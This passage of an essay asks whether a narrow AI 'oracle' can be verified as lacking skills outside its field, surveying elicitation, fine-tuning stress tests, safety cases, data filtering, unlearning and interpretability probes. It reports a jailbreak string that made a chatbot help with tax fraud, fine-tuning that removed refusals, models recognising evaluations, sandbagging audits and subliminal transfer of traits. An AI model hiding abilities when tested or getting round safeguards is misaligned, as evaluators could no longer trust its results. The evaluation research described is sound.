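The danger returns if the services work together too closely. In *Risks and mitigation strategies*, Armstrong imagines AIs with different skills and compatible motivations forming a "super-committee". Its members could share information so quickly that no group of people could out-think it, and people might come to regard it as one AI. The committee could be general even if every member was narrow. Drexler also lists many risks, including that his services could help somebody build a dangerous agent and that competition could favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

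The products that people use to get answers have mostly developed as Gwern expected. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it could only reply with text. Within a year it could search the web and run code, and by 2025 it could spend many minutes researching a report or operate a browser for the user. Each addition helped give users the current facts and finished work they wanted. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents had two of the same abilities, reading and running code, even though the company wanted only an answer from them.

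Drexler was right that large tasks would be divided among many systems, but he had focused specialists in mind. OpenAI's effort used thousands of agents in separate groups, its coding tool Codex to collect their ideas, and GPT-6 Astra to write the formal proof. The agents were copies of a single model, and Codex and GPT-6 Astra are built to handle many kinds of work. Developers have so far found it easier to give one general model many different jobs than to train a specialist for each. Specialist models are still used mainly where the data isn't text, as with proteins and weather, and a general agent may well run them.

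A company can also sell the same general model to engineers, lawyers and advertisers, which spreads the cost of training over far more customers than a fluid-dynamics oracle could attract. That advantage would remain even if the narrow oracle were slightly better at fluid dynamics.

The fourth premise requires only that a narrow oracle be worth having, and solvers, AlphaFold and GraphCast all are. The people who use a narrow oracle must themselves read the literature, describe a rattling pump in equations and decide which calculation to run next. Handing those jobs to a general agent would be faster, but the narrow oracle would then be one tool of a system that has a great deal of information about people.

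## What verification must show, and how far testing can show it

A narrow technical oracle can be worth having, but Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider it relatively safe only if someone can verify its limits. A programmer can verify the limits of an ordinary flow solver by reading its code. Nobody can inspect an oracle that learned from data and tell what it can do, so the obvious approach is to give it tasks and see which ones it fails.

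### The claim to verify

"It knows only fluid dynamics" can't be literally true of an oracle that takes questions in English. The developer needs a claim that a test could refute: for every field outside the permitted one, the oracle's performance stays below a stated threshold, whatever the prompt and whatever further training or tools people add within a stated budget. In symbols,

max *S*(*f*, *e*) < *t*(*f*) for every field *f* outside the permitted one,

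where *S* is the oracle's score, *t*(*f*) is the threshold for that field, and the maximum covers every way *e* of using the oracle that stays within the budget.

The *permitted field* needs a boundary. Fluid dynamics uses calculus and programming, so the developer has to permit those too, or the claim will be false. The boundary also determines which dangers the claim doesn't cover. How a toxic gas would spread through a railway station is a question in fluid dynamics, so an oracle could answer it well and the claim would still be true.

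The *threshold* can't be zero, because a system that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options per question gets about a quarter of the answers right. It's more useful to compare people who have the oracle with people who don't. If campaign staff write speeches no better with the oracle than without it, its skill at speeches hardly matters.

"Whatever the prompt" covers prompts that people wouldn't normally write, such as the string of odd characters that got a health chatbot to help with tax fraud. It also covers any documents that fit in the prompt.

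Without a *budget* for the data and computing power testers may use, the claim that an oracle is limited to its domain would be false of almost any large neural network. With enough text and computing power, someone could overwrite what a fluid-dynamics network had learned and turn it into a general language model. Tools raise a similar problem, since an oracle with access to a general chatbot could pass on the chatbot's answers. So the developer has to specify the budget and list the permitted tools.

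The claim that an oracle is narrow is much easier to refute than to establish. One good campaign speech proves that an oracle can write one, but an oracle that has written a thousand bad speeches may still be able to write a good one. If one prompt in a million brought out a good speech, 1,000 random prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the oracle's ability. Establishing narrowness requires an upper bound, and testers can treat the score as one only by assuming that they tried hard enough to bring the ability out.

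### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property of input and output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Narrowness is such a property, so no program can always tell from an oracle's code whether the oracle is narrow. A program that could do so would make testing unnecessary.

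The proof uses Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to AI models. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program can write a campaign speech. For any program *P*, a programmer could write a new program that runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, passes the user's request to a general language model. The new program can write a speech exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect checker.

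This doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is narrow, which is sometimes easy. For example, a program that prints "42" in reply to every question can't write speeches. A checker that was allowed to answer "can't tell" would also be useful, as long as its other answers were always right. Developers could build oracles simple enough for it to handle.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's structure, such as whether its description has at most 100 states. But its conclusion that no verifier can certify a general AI's safe behaviour over all inputs goes too far, because the theorem rules out only a verifier that has to judge every program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses a different formal framework and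 finds that even for arbitrary machines, the theorem can't in general determine whether a machine has a given trait. A developer with one oracle to verify doesn't need to settle that broader question.

In principle, testers could try every prompt of a given length on a language model, but in practice there are too many. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Unless a proof about the model's internal workings can replace exhaustive testing, testers have to rely on a tiny, carefully chosen sample.

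### How much elicitation can raise a score

*Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a system is capable of, through prompting, tools or further training. An oracle that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may have misunderstood the format or stopped too early. Testers can make much better use of an oracle by building a *harness* (or *scaffold*), software that prepares its prompts, runs its tools and checks its replies.

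In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong AI models build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the weaker model on 3,900 questions about what characters in short stories know, believe and want, knowledge that a technical oracle is supposed to lack. The builders could practise on only 195 sample questions and couldn't retrain the model. The best harness raised the model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91.

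A tester who had stopped at 0.49 would have badly underestimated what people could do with this model. But much of the improvement came from ordinary code that did the reasoning instead of the model. For example, if Ana puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them, a few lines of code that record who was in the room can work out where Ana will look. On one of the four sets of questions, the best harnesses reduced the whole task to rules like these.

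A high score with a harness doesn't prove that the oracle has the skill. Testers can check by replacing the oracle with a program that answers at random and running the same harness. If the score falls only from 0.91 to 0.89, nearly all the skill is in the harness. If it falls to 0.55, the oracle was contributing a lot.

The effect of a harness, or scaffold, is also hard to predict. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were included. One scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may account for some of the difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds,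 but Opus gained the most of the three Anthropic models on the harder tasks. He also cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

### Fine-tuning as a stress test

Further training can reveal skills that prompts and tools don't. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was trained by rewarding correct answers to a single problem. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. One problem can't teach that much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

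The main reason to fine-tune an oracle during testing is to find out how close it already is to having forbidden skills. If a little training is enough to make a fluid-dynamics oracle write speeches well, it was probably close to having that skill all along. Testers should therefore measure how much data and computing power it takes to bring the oracle up to the threshold in a forbidden field. The risk that someone will retrain the oracle to write speeches is a lesser concern, because few people would pay to do that when they could download a free general model that already writes them.

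OpenAI tried a version of this on gpt-oss, a general model it planned to let anyone download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe trying to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. They imagined a skilled adversary with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

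Biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score. Part of the gain came from removing refusals, which fell to nearly 0% on unsafe requests. A tester would have been wrong to conclude from the original zero that the model lacked the knowledge.

In computer security, fine-tuning made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and without hints it solved none of the tasks set in simulated networks. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several attempted steps, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and a better harness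 might fix some of these. They also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so they may have missed the model's best performance.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well a limit on a model's knowledge withstands further training. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed certain dangerous biology. The models' knowledge of that biology stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about it. Several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers added after training.

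That result is much more informative than a low score alone because it shows how hard somebody tried to raise the score. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the models' original training, so a richer adversary could try much harder. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the models could use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents, so testers need to try these methods both separately and together.

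A developer could judge such a result by training other networks of the same size on the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model writes persuasive letters well after 1,000 examples and a network with no previous training needs 50 million. An oracle that needed 20 million would have started with very little relevant skill, while one that needed only 3,000 would effectively be a general model. Any oracle that reads English will have some advantage over an untrained network, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much is acceptable.

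### Writing it up as a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long used them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how a developer might argue that an AI model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They call this an *inability* argument because the claim has to hold even without safeguards.

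The template starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until tests can support each of them. For example, it narrows "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" to "the model can't help a non-expert attack vital infrastructure as well as a trainee security specialist could", and then to a claim about the model's score on a set of practice challenges. At each step, the developer must explain why the narrower claim supports the broader one and list the *defeaters*, which are reasons it might not.

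*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard structure for inability arguments. Applied to a fluid-dynamics oracle, it would require the developer to defend these claims:

- The testers have identified the main ways that skills outside fluid dynamics could lead to harm.
- They have chosen tasks that the oracle would have to be able to do before it could cause those harms.
- The oracle fails these tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
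- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability an oracle of this kind has.
- The oracle will remain unable to do the tasks as people update it.
- The testers are about as good at finding dangerous uses as the users, or the oracle itself, would be.

Only the claim that the oracle fails the tasks comes directly from test scores. The other claims depend on judgement, so a developer could report excellent results and still have a weak case. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks the system does badly. They recommend independent review and suggest attaching a probability to each claim. If the six claims above were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%.

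Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest routes to harm, since a system that can't manage those probably can't manage harder ones. This makes sense for a general model but is risky for a narrow one, whose abilities can be very uneven. For example, the program that chooses political messages for voters would fail an easy conversation test while doing its one dangerous job well.

Developers also have to keep inability separate from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes control arguments, in which the design stops a system from using its abilities, from intrinsic arguments, which rely on the system's own behaviour. Its example of an intrinsic argument combines the claim that a system can't cause serious harm with evidence that its training makes it refuse dangerous requests. That evidence wouldn't support a claim that an oracle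 is narrow, because extra training can remove refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with nearly all of gpt-oss's.

### What the tests can miss

The most basic gap is a field that nobody thought to test. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the core difficulty for AI safety cases may be uncertainty about whether developers have found all the relevant risks. Testing fields at random has the same weakness as checking answers at random. An oracle that showed no forbidden skill in 60 fields drawn from a list of 2,000 might still have such skills in nearly 100 fields on the list. Nobody has a complete list, because people keep inventing new fields and new ways to do harm.

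Some abilities appear only when skills are combined. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testers can't try them all. The combined skills may even belong to different systems. In one of the persuasion experiments, a small language model became much more persuasive when a second model chose among its replies, which a test of either model alone wouldn't have revealed. A fluid-dynamics oracle that couldn't write a letter might still be good at ranking letters that another program wrote.

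Another problem is that a system may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in normal use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions about where the records came from. They scored the models by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest release scored highest.

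Li and colleagues ran into the elicitation problem themselves. When they used the same questions for every model, some scores were as much as 0.08 too low, so they chose questions separately for each model. They measured only whether models can recognise tests, which doesn't prove that the models act on that recognition.

Models also show signs of recognizing tests outside such experiments. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research test it was taking, and says that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. In a trial round reported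 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looking for deliberate underperformance did well but didn't meet every criterion for winning.

An oracle that knew only fluid dynamics would have little idea what an AI test looks like. Testers can't assume the oracle is this ignorant, because that is what they are trying to establish. But they can measure how well it recognises tests, and count a high score as evidence against the developer's claim that it knows only fluid dynamics.

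### A test plan for a fluid-dynamics oracle

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an oracle with seven billion parameters from scratch on flow simulations, engineering textbooks and papers about fluids. The oracle takes questions and replies in English. The company says it is good at fluid dynamics and the related mathematics and programming, but at little else. The testers may use a million dollars' worth of computing, 300 million tokens of training text, any documents that fit in a prompt and any software except another general AI model. These limits and the thresholds below are invented.

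| What the testers measure | What they compare it with | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| How far the oracle's letters change readers' views on a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100 | A plain list of the same facts | The letters move readers at least 2 points further |
| Answers about what people in stories know and believe | The same harness with random answers in place of the oracle's | The oracle adds at least 5 percentage points |
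| Predictions of people's choices in experiments | A rule that people repeat their last choice | The oracle predicts at least 2% more choices correctly |
| Work by engineers on problems in chemistry, biology and computer security | Similar engineers without the oracle | The oracle raises their scores by at least 5 percentage points |
| Running a small business in a simulation | A simple fixed strategy | The oracle earns at least 10% more |
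| Questions in ten fields that the testers choose after the company hands over the oracle | A threshold for each field, set before testing | The oracle reaches any threshold |
| Telling records of tests from records of real use | Guessing, which scores 0.5 | The oracle scores at least 0.6 |

The testers would start with fluid dynamics itself. If the oracle did badly there too, its low scores in other fields might only mean that the testers had set it up wrongly. They would also run the same tests on a general model trained to refuse everything except fluid dynamics. If that model passed, the tests would be too weak to show anything about the oracle.

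They would then repeat each measurement with better prompts, supplied documents, a harness and fine-tuning, first separately and finally all together. During fine-tuning they would test the oracle after 10,000 tokens, 100,000 tokens and so on up to 300 million, to see how quickly it improved. Reaching any threshold within the budget would refute the claim. If the scores were still rising quickly when the budget ran out, the company could make only a weak claim, because a slightly larger budget might be enough to reach a threshold.

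The tests also have to be large enough to detect a failure. Suppose the changes in readers' ratings of the policy have a standard deviation of 20 points. If 50 people read the letters, 50 read the plain list, and both groups' ratings change by the same amount on average, the letters' true advantage could still be as much as 6.6 points at 95% confidence, so the test would be of little use for checking a 2-point threshold. With 2,000 readers in each group, the same result would put the advantage below about 1 point, and the oracle would pass.

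Running many tests creates the opposite risk. If each test wrongly failed a narrow oracle 5% of the time, a narrow oracle given 20 independent tests would fail at least one about 64% of the time. The testers should repeat any failed test with new questions before they declare the claim false. They shouldn't give the company the old questions in the meantime, since it could train the oracle to answer them wrongly.

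A confirmed failure wouldn't necessarily make the oracle useless. If it turned out to be good at heat transfer, the company could add that to the permitted field and explain why it was harmless. But the company could no longer call an oracle that wrote persuasive letters well narrow in the sense that the 2012 argument requires. If the oracle passed every test, the company could report only that skilled testers with a stated budget had failed to find a forbidden skill in the version they tested. Any later training could change the oracle's abilities, so a new version would have to go through the plan again.

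## Checking the training data and the inside of the model

A fluid-dynamics oracle could pass every test and still have a skill that the tests didn't bring out. Its developer can also check the training data, which shows what the oracle had a chance to learn, and the numbers inside the network, which may show what it learned. If an oracle has never read anything about politics, it's easier to believe that it writes bad campaign speeches because it can't write better ones.

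### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly simple filter to produce models that still lacked certain dangerous knowledge of biology after long retraining. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents removed from the final stage and restored those that appeared harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the models.

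When the filtered models had to rate possible answers one at a time, they did no better than guessing on the dangerous biology. The filter didn't make them noticeably worse at anything else, but it discarded a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

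A filter can be more precise if it removes words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine out of language models while leaving biology in. Their classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the text on both sides, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In the strictest version, a placeholder replaced each medical token, and the model was not trained to predict the missing word.

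The largest of these models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated the false claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The filtered models' scores fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in other subjects.

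Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models, probably because they would have learned more from the removed text. Labeling mistakes made filtering much less effective, though Rathi and Radford could partly make up for a poor classifier by discarding more text and training a larger model. *DETER* (2026), which describes another way of suppressing a subject during training, cites their finding that filtering works less well when it starts late in training. A company therefore can't expect to make a general model ignorant of a subject by filtering only the last part of its training data.

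All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the largest general models. That matters less for a domain-limited oracle, which might need only a few billion parameters.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

It would be cheaper to train a general model and remove the unwanted knowledge afterwards. Researchers call this *unlearning*. One of the best-known methods, RMU, trains the finished model so that text on the forbidden subject produces scrambled activity inside the network, while other text produces roughly the same activity as before.

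Unlearning seems mostly to hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites experiments by Deeb and Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that several unlearning methods had supposedly removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls a study by Łucki and colleagues the most thorough attempt to break such methods. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was about as easy to undo as refusal training.

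Shilov and colleagues compared RMU with data filtering on models trained on Wikipedia. After RMU had suppressed a model's knowledge of biology, training on 13 million tokens of biology text restored it to normal. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach that level. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the effect of the strictest filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

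O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of the biology. In models that had learned it and then gone through *circuit breaking*, another method that scrambles internal activity, much of the knowledge quickly came back. These models couldn't have learned the biology from Wikipedia text in so few steps, so they must have retained it after circuit breaking.

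A developer could use the same method on an oracle. If a fluid-dynamics oracle became more persuasive after extra training on flow simulations, it would almost certainly have had a hidden skill at persuasion. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence that it had no such skill, because unrelated training might not reveal a well-hidden one.

Filtering isn't permanent either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They think the main obstacle is finding good training text, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Someone retraining an oracle to persuade people would not face that obstacle, because advertisements, speeches and sales manuals are easy to find. An oracle's ignorance of people is therefore useful mainly as evidence about the version its developer tested,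 and much less as protection against someone who wants to retrain it.

### Putting a subject in a removable part

Some researchers are trying to give language models something like the detachable module of knowledge that *Thinking inside the box* assumed. In an early attempt, *Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a language model so that 20 words connected with virology, such as "vaccine" and "herpes", updated only a small part of it, and then deleted that part. Even after some retraining on virology, the model was much worse at predicting text about dangerous biology and only slightly worse at predicting ordinary educational text. The model's loss of ability extended well beyond the 20 words, which suggests that related knowledge had also collected in the deleted part.

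Shilov and colleagues developed this further in their Wikipedia experiment. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training adjusted only the reserved part. For a sample of other articles, they switched that part off so that the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero, and the model then took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the most strictly filtered model. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

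Its main advantage is that it works even when some text isn't labelled correctly. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have let all of it through. With the reserved part removed, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled examples had made the reserved part good at Spanish, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish went there too.

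Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave models separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Operators can switch any combination on or off. In models of up to five billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. When half the training text had no labels, the modules kept the unwanted subjects out much better than filtering did.

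This is close to the module that the 2012 paper imagined, but a domain-limited oracle would need the reverse arrangement. Here, the part that always stays on is a general language model, and the modules hold a few specialities. Switching off virology leaves a model that knows nearly everything else. A developer who wanted an oracle for fluid dynamics would have to confine all knowledge about people to a removable module. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate wanted and unwanted abilities cleanly when they overlap a lot.

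### Evo 2 and the protein models

Biologists have filtered the training data of models that don't learn from human language. Evo 2, a model of DNA, learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, from every branch of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them.

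Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on some of the missing material, which improved some of the abilities it had lacked. It's hard to say how much of the loss this reversed, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model at several sizes. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and barely changed their other predictions. But further training on the missing material restored nearly all the lost performance at little cost.

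This shows that a narrow system may not stay narrow. These models had no knowledge of politics or persuasion, yet extending them into a neighbouring field took little work. They already knew a great deal about proteins, which gave them a head start on the proteins they hadn't seen. A fluid-dynamics oracle would probably have a similar head start in heat transfer but a much smaller one in psychology. A developer therefore has the best chance of excluding subjects that are far from what the oracle knows.

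### What the remaining data gives away

A model can still learn something about a subject when documents about it are kept out of the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from sentences quoted in a few of its English training documents.

A model can also work out a fact that no single document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. After training on the results of individual coin tosses, models could say whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. But these were 2024 models, so their failures are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of 2026 would miss.

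The Paris experiment relied on a model that already knew about Paris. An oracle trained only on engineering would have less to connect the clues to, but it might not need much. Suppose its training data includes ten years of maintenance records from a pumping station, with the time of every fault and repair. Even if no record mentions tiredness, the oracle could learn that repairs made at four in the morning tend to fail, which is a small but useful fact about people.

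False documents can also help a model answer questions on a subject it is meant not to know. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents rewritten to make the dangerous biology wrong, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. Instead, it often raised the models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with the vocabulary, which made the answers easier to guess.

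Training data can influence a model in ways that have no visible connection with the text. The experiment in which sequences of numbers passed on misalignment is an example of *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on the data sometimes picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a teacher that was told it was obsessed with cats. After training only on the teacher's numbers, a student might begin its reply to an ordinary question with "Purrfect!"

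A filter that looks for text about cats can't catch this, because the data contains no such text. The danger to an oracle may be limited, though. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started as copies of the same model, but not when they started as different models. The 2026 paper, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If that's right, other training methods may not pass on traits in this way. A developer can reduce the risk by training the oracle from scratch and recording which data came from other AI models.

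*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work internally, points out that clean training data also can't rule out abilities a model gets later from tools such as online search.

### Whether a filter could remove knowledge of people

Most of these experiments removed a subject with fairly clear boundaries, such as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text in the Wikipedia experiment. Knowledge of people, by contrast, appears in almost everything people write.

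O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, and less well for general tendencies, such as using abusive language. Other researchers who filtered toxic text out of their training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. A model can be rude without special knowledge, since it only has to combine ordinary words in an unpleasant way.

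Some knowledge of people is factual, such as the fact that shoppers respond to prices ending in 99. A filter could remove a lot of that. But much of persuasion depends on more general skills, such as noticing what the reader already believes and putting the most convincing point first. A model could learn these from any text in which one person explains something to another.

An experiment by Roland and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic and left out some of the topics. A model that had read no stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. It had learned most of what it needed from the other stories, which use the same words and kinds of character. Knowledge of people is much harder to separate from human writing than stories about deadlines are from other stories.

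Suppose a developer starts with 500 billion tokens of general text, a fifth of it plainly about people, and her filter removes 99% of that fifth. A billion tokens about people would remain, more than three times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to retrain their models. These figures are invented, but almost any plausible ones lead to the same conclusion.

Building the training data from nothing, adding only what the oracle needs, is safer than filtering a copy of the internet. Flow simulations and tables of material properties contain very little about people. The developer could also rewrite textbooks as equations with short technical notes, though this would make the oracle's English somewhat worse. She would then know roughly how much human writing the oracle had been trained on, whereas with a filtered copy of the internet she would know only what her classifier had recognised.

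### Reading a variable from inside a network

A developer can also examine the finished network. As a neural network processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that tries to read something off that list. For a linear probe, the estimate is

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *h*s are the activations and the *w*s and *b* are numbers that the researcher fits to examples.

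Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that predicts chess moves can tell strong players from weak ones. She runs it on thousands of games by players of known strength and records the activations. She then chooses the *w*s and *b* so that *s* comes out positive for strong players and negative for weak ones. With only three activations, 0.2, −1.1 and 0.7, weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, and *b* = 0.1, the estimate is

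0.1 + 1.1 + 1.4 + 0.1 = 2.7,

so the probe classes the player as strong. If it also gets most *new* games right, the activations contain information about skill.

That doesn't prove the network learned anything about skill. The moves themselves show how well someone plays, and a probe might detect this in any network that passes the moves along. The researcher should therefore fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. If the trained network gave 90% accuracy and the random one 65%, training would account for the difference.

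A network might also contain information that it never uses. To find out, the researcher can change the activations and see whether the output changes as she expects.

### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on records of chess games played by people. The model's only task was to predict the next character in the record, and Karvonen gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board. Linear probes showed that the model tracked the positions of the pieces, and Karvonen could edit this internal representation of the board.

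The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because a beginner and a master often make different moves in the same position. Karvonen found a pattern of activations that represented skill and added it to the model's activations, which raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. So the model was using its estimate. Before the change, it sometimes predicted a weaker player's moves although it was capable of better ones.

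This chess model is about as narrow as a language model can be. It reads and writes only chess notation and was trained only on chess games, but it still has a model of humans. A filter that searched its training data for psychology would have found none, because the information about people was in their moves.

Karvonen contrasts his result with earlier work on a model that learned the board game Othello from randomly generated games. Random games have no players whose skill a model could estimate. This is a reason to train a technical oracle on simulations where possible.

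The chess model is also harmless, because it can predict that an opponent is likely to blunder but can't send him messages. If a developer promised an oracle with no model of humans at all, even a chess program might not meet that standard, and meeting it would bring little benefit. It makes more sense to look for the variables a manipulator would need, such as how much the reader knows about the subject, whether she is in a hurry and whether she is likely to check the answer.

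The developer could collect engineers' questions, ask the engineers about their experience and deadlines, and fit probes for both. An oracle that reads English would probably have some information about experience, because beginners use different words. It would be more worrying if the oracle used that information without a technical reason, for example by giving less evidence to people who seemed unlikely to check.

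### What it means when a probe finds nothing

If a probe finds no sign of a variable, the network may lack it, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer or used too few examples. The network may also store the variable in a form that a linear formula can't read. Researchers can only probe for variables they have thought of. Karvonen thought to test for skill, but a model trained on people's games may have learned other things about the players that nobody has thought of.

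A probe can also make a model appear to know a subject it never learned. Rathi and Radford used probes to test whether models trained on data filtered to remove medicine could tell medical words from other words. The probes did almost as well on these models as on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. An inspector who relied on such a probe might have concluded that the filter had failed.

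The researchers think the models were only separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Probes fitted to tell neurology from infectious disease did much worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. An inspector checking an oracle for knowledge of people should therefore test both whether it can recognise a sentence about feelings and whether its activations distinguish a reassured reader from a merely polite one.

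A *sparse autoencoder* lets researchers search without choosing the variable first. This second network breaks the activations into thousands of separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. Rathi and Radford used one with about 16,000 features, from a model in Google's Gemma family, to help label their training data. An AI model described each feature based on the text that activated it. Rathi and Radford discarded features with unreliable descriptions and were left with 600 that concerned medicine, from health in general to research on a single drug.

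A developer could make the same kind of list for an oracle and check it for features about readers, trust or persuasion. Finding a cluster of them would be strong evidence that the oracle isn't narrow, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it is, because the descriptions are sometimes wrong and the features don't capture everything in the network. Rathi and Radford note that sparse autoencoders are worse than simple probes at sorting text into categories, even when researchers know which categories they want.

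Like behavioural tests, interpretability research in 2026 is therefore much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. O'Brien and colleagues say researchers have hardly studied what real ignorance, as opposed to suppressed knowledge, looks like inside a network. They released their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could compare them.

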